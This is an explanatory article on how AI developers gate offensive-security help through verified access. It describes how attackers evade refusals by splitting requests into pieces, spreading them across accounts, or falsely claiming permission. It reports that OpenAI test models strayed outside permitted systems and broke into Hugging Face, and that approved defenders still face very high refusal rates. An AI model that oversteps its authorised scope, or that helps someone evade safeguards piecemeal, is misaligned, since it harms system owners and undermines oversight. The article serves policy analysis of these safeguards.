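An attacker can avoid a high contribution rating by asking for an attack in pieces. Suppose a model's policy is to refuse any request whose answer would complete more than 10% of an attack. If the attack has 20 equal parts, the attacker can ask for each separately and get all of them, because each is 5% of the whole.

The framework partly allows for this because it rates a request by the most it could contribute to any plausible attack. But Linder and colleagues also want controls that assess requests together, because requests that look minor on their own can add up to decisive help. They cite GTG-1002, an AI-run espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, as a case where this happened.

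A control that assesses a person's requests together might block penetration testers as well as criminals, because both groups' requests add up to an attack, unless it also had a way to distinguish them. A criminal could also spread the requests over several accounts or models, so that no single developer sees them all.

### Why a stated purpose is weak evidence

Anyone can claim to have permission to test a system, and the claim becomes less informative once making it gets more help from a model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in ten is an attacker, and that 60% of defenders but only 5% of attackers mention having permission. A user who mentions it has less than a 1% chance of being an attacker, so a developer might reasonably train the model to help such users more readily. Attackers then learn to make the same claim, and once they all do, a user who makes it has about a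 16% chance of being an attacker, compared with 10% for users overall.

Judging a request by its stated purpose also makes decisions less consistent, because the same work can get a different answer when the user explains it differently. In the tests described earlier, explaining the purpose made some models stricter and others more lenient.

An admission of bad intent is much better evidence than a claim of good intent, because honest users have little reason to invent one. Anthropic refuses requests with stated malicious intent even from professionals it has vetted. But this catches only careless attackers, because others can leave their intent out.

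A user's stated purpose can still help determine what kind of answer a model should give. If a user wants to detect an attack, the model can write a detection rule instead of an exploit. The rule meets an honest user's need and is of little use to someone who lied about their purpose, so the model can provide it without verifying the explanation.

In covert tests, staff at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) got past the safeguards of all four chatbots. GAO's summary, *Artificial Intelligence*, doesn't say whether they did so by giving false purposes.

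### What identity adds

Knowing who is asking changes the probability that a request comes from an attacker, whatever its content. Suppose that attackers ask for working exploits 20 times as often as other users do. If one user in 1,000 is an attacker, a user who asks for an exploit has about a 2% chance of being an attacker. If vetting cuts the share of attackers to one in 100,000, that chance falls to about 0.02%. A developer could reasonably refuse the unvetted user and help the vetted one, even though their requests are identical.

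A person's identity also stays the same when they reword a request or delete a .git folder. Checking identity should therefore make access more predictable, provided that the safeguards act on the result.

Verified access schemes give vetted people or organisations a model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic each run one, and both have changed theirs several times this year.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

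OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and later added tiers for people willing to prove that they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI now calls the program Daybreak Trusted Access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced the current two tiers in August, when many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models.

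Daybreak Blue is for most security teams, doing work such as code review, malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red is for authorised security assessments and advanced vulnerability research, and gives access to models OpenAI has trained for this work. Individuals must be at least 18 and can apply only for Blue, though a few have Red as an exception. OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, security work and identity. It then weighs the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen security more widely, and buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

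The access each tier gives also depends on the model. Blue reduces refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red. Even Red doesn't include GPT-6 Cyber, which needs separate approval. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI initially offered the model to only a few customers because of fears about misuse.

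Approved users may work only on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't pass their access to customers. OpenAI enforces these rules with identity checks, monitoring and legal attestations. Its models could stray outside the permitted systems even if the user means no harm, as its test models did when they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the new model to stay within the scope that researchers set.

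### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic opened its scheme in mid-April with one level of access and moved to three tiers in October. Its *Cyber Verification Program* describes the tiers as follows.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether vulnerabilities are real | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
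| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Every tier includes Mythos 5.2, so independent researchers can now apply to use the Mythos line, which in June was available only to a few trusted partners.

Individuals need a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation has to supply its business registration details, describe its security work and attest that it protects its accounts. Red Team Access requires background checks on staff and proof of relevant experience, which for a testing firm could be recent credit for finding a published vulnerability. A small firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a recent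 example of its work. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

Some activities remain off limits in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data, attacks that overload a service, and anything that causes physical damage. The scheme also does not change safeguards in other fields, such as biology.

Anthropic normally keeps participants' data so that it can look for misuse, and by default people review what its automated systems flag. Some organisations are exempt from this retention, but for others it could be a serious drawback in an emergency like Hugging Face's, when the logs they want to analyse may contain stolen passwords.

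### Admissions and waiting times

Neither company's programme page gives the number of people admitted. In April, OpenAI was aiming to admit thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, according to Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders*. Project Glasswing, whose members Anthropic is moving into its top tier, started with about fifty organisations and later added 150 more, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*.

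Approval can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon, but that was in the scheme's first weeks, when it had only one level. Anthropic now says high demand is slowing its reviews for Red Team Access. Two days is a reasonable wait for someone planning next month's work but far too long for a team with an intruder in its network, so defenders need to apply before an emergency.

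### Refusals after approval

Vetting tells the developer who the user is, but the model may refuse anyway. OpenAI measured this with a set of advanced requests, such as ones for chains of exploits or ways round a login. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share that each set-up completed:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
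| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removes the separate filters around GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves the model unchanged. Vetting the user and removing the filters gained only half a percentage point on these requests, because the model's trained refusals still blocked nearly all of them. The large improvement came from training a different model.

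This also affects how to interpret the finding by Saebo and colleagues that almost all refusals by closed models came from filters. When a filter blocks a request first, nobody sees what the model would have done. The models' training might have led them to refuse some of these requests anyway, but the two tests used different requests, so they can't show how many.

OpenAI wrote the requests and was promoting GPT-5.6-Cyber, so it had reason to choose work that the ordinary model refuses. Blue isn't meant for most of these tasks either, and the figures don't show how often Blue users encounter refusals in incident response or code review. But it's hard to dismiss the result as selection bias, since 98% of the requests failed even after approval.

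Anthropic likewise warns approved users that refusals and classifiers may still block permitted work, but it does not say how often this happens. Some offensive security researchers have complained about both the guardrails and the vetting.

Vetting also adds administrative causes of refusal. OpenAI's reduced refusals are off by default, so an approved user who forgets to turn the setting on gets the standard safeguards. If an organisation on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose their special access until it is back under the limit. A verified defender who is refused has to consider these causes as well as the model, the filter and chance.

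### Who gets left out

Independent researchers are the most obviously disadvantaged. Both companies admit them to the lower tier, but they generally can't get access to the tier for building exploits, however skilled they are. Anthropic's lower tier covers checking that a vulnerability is real, which may be enough for many people who hunt bugs for rewards. It's unclear how much checking the tier allows, because the best way to confirm a vulnerability may be to build a working exploit.

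A classifier still has to draw that line from the content of the request, so in practice verified access gives different people different limits but doesn't replace judging by content. Linder and colleagues suggest using their framework to write a separate policy for each level of verification. That seems sensible, but the policies would still depend on rating requests reliably, a problem the framework hasn't solved.

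Researchers outside the United States may have a harder time. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for turning an applicant down, including the legal environment where an organisation operates and the risk that somebody could compel it to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These are reasonable concerns about a model that can build exploits, but researchers can't do much about the laws where they work, and attackers in the same country can still use open-weight models.

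OpenAI argues in its account of Daybreak that advanced defensive abilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few". In September it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, according to *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. Local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers are among those who can register their interest, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*. The money should help defenders who can't afford the best models, though it does less for those who can afford them but don't qualify.

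### Stolen accounts

A criminal who can't pass the checks can try to steal an account from someone who has passed them. If 10,000 people had verified accounts and criminals took over one in a thousand each year, they would gain ten accounts with weaker safeguards, each more useful to a hacker than an ordinary account.

The companies therefore demand better account security from verified users. OpenAI announced that from September all individual accounts in Daybreak would need hardware security keys, small devices that a thief can't copy over the internet. Organisations using GPT-6 Cyber can connect only from approved internet addresses. Anthropic makes participants replace their API keys, the passwords that programs use, at least every seven days. A key stolen at a random point in the week will still work for three and a half days on average, long enough to do a lot of damage. From 15 December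 Anthropic will stop allowing API keys for Defense Access.

A verified employee can still decide to misuse the access. Background checks may help a little, but the main protection is monitoring, because the developer can connect what the employee did to a real name. That should deter people more than refusing an anonymous user would.

### Private gatekeepers

Verified access lets two companies decide who may use some of the best tools for defending software. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic's page mentions no appeal to anyone outside the company.

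Security firms depend on these decisions most. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service or product a firm offers to customers, and doesn't yet accept products in which customers can prompt the model themselves. OpenAI also sells security tools, so it has a say in which of its competitors can build on its models, but it runs a partner programme for such companies. A firm that one developer rejects can try another or use an open-weight model.

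Governments may not be better at deciding who should have access. The US order in June was aimed only at foreign nationals but ended up cutting off everyone. Professional bodies could do some of the checking. Anthropic already accepts accreditation from CREST, which certifies penetration testers, as evidence for Red Team Access. If every developer accepted the same credential, testers would have to prove their identity and experience only once. But a tester who was wrongly denied the credential might then be refused by every developer.
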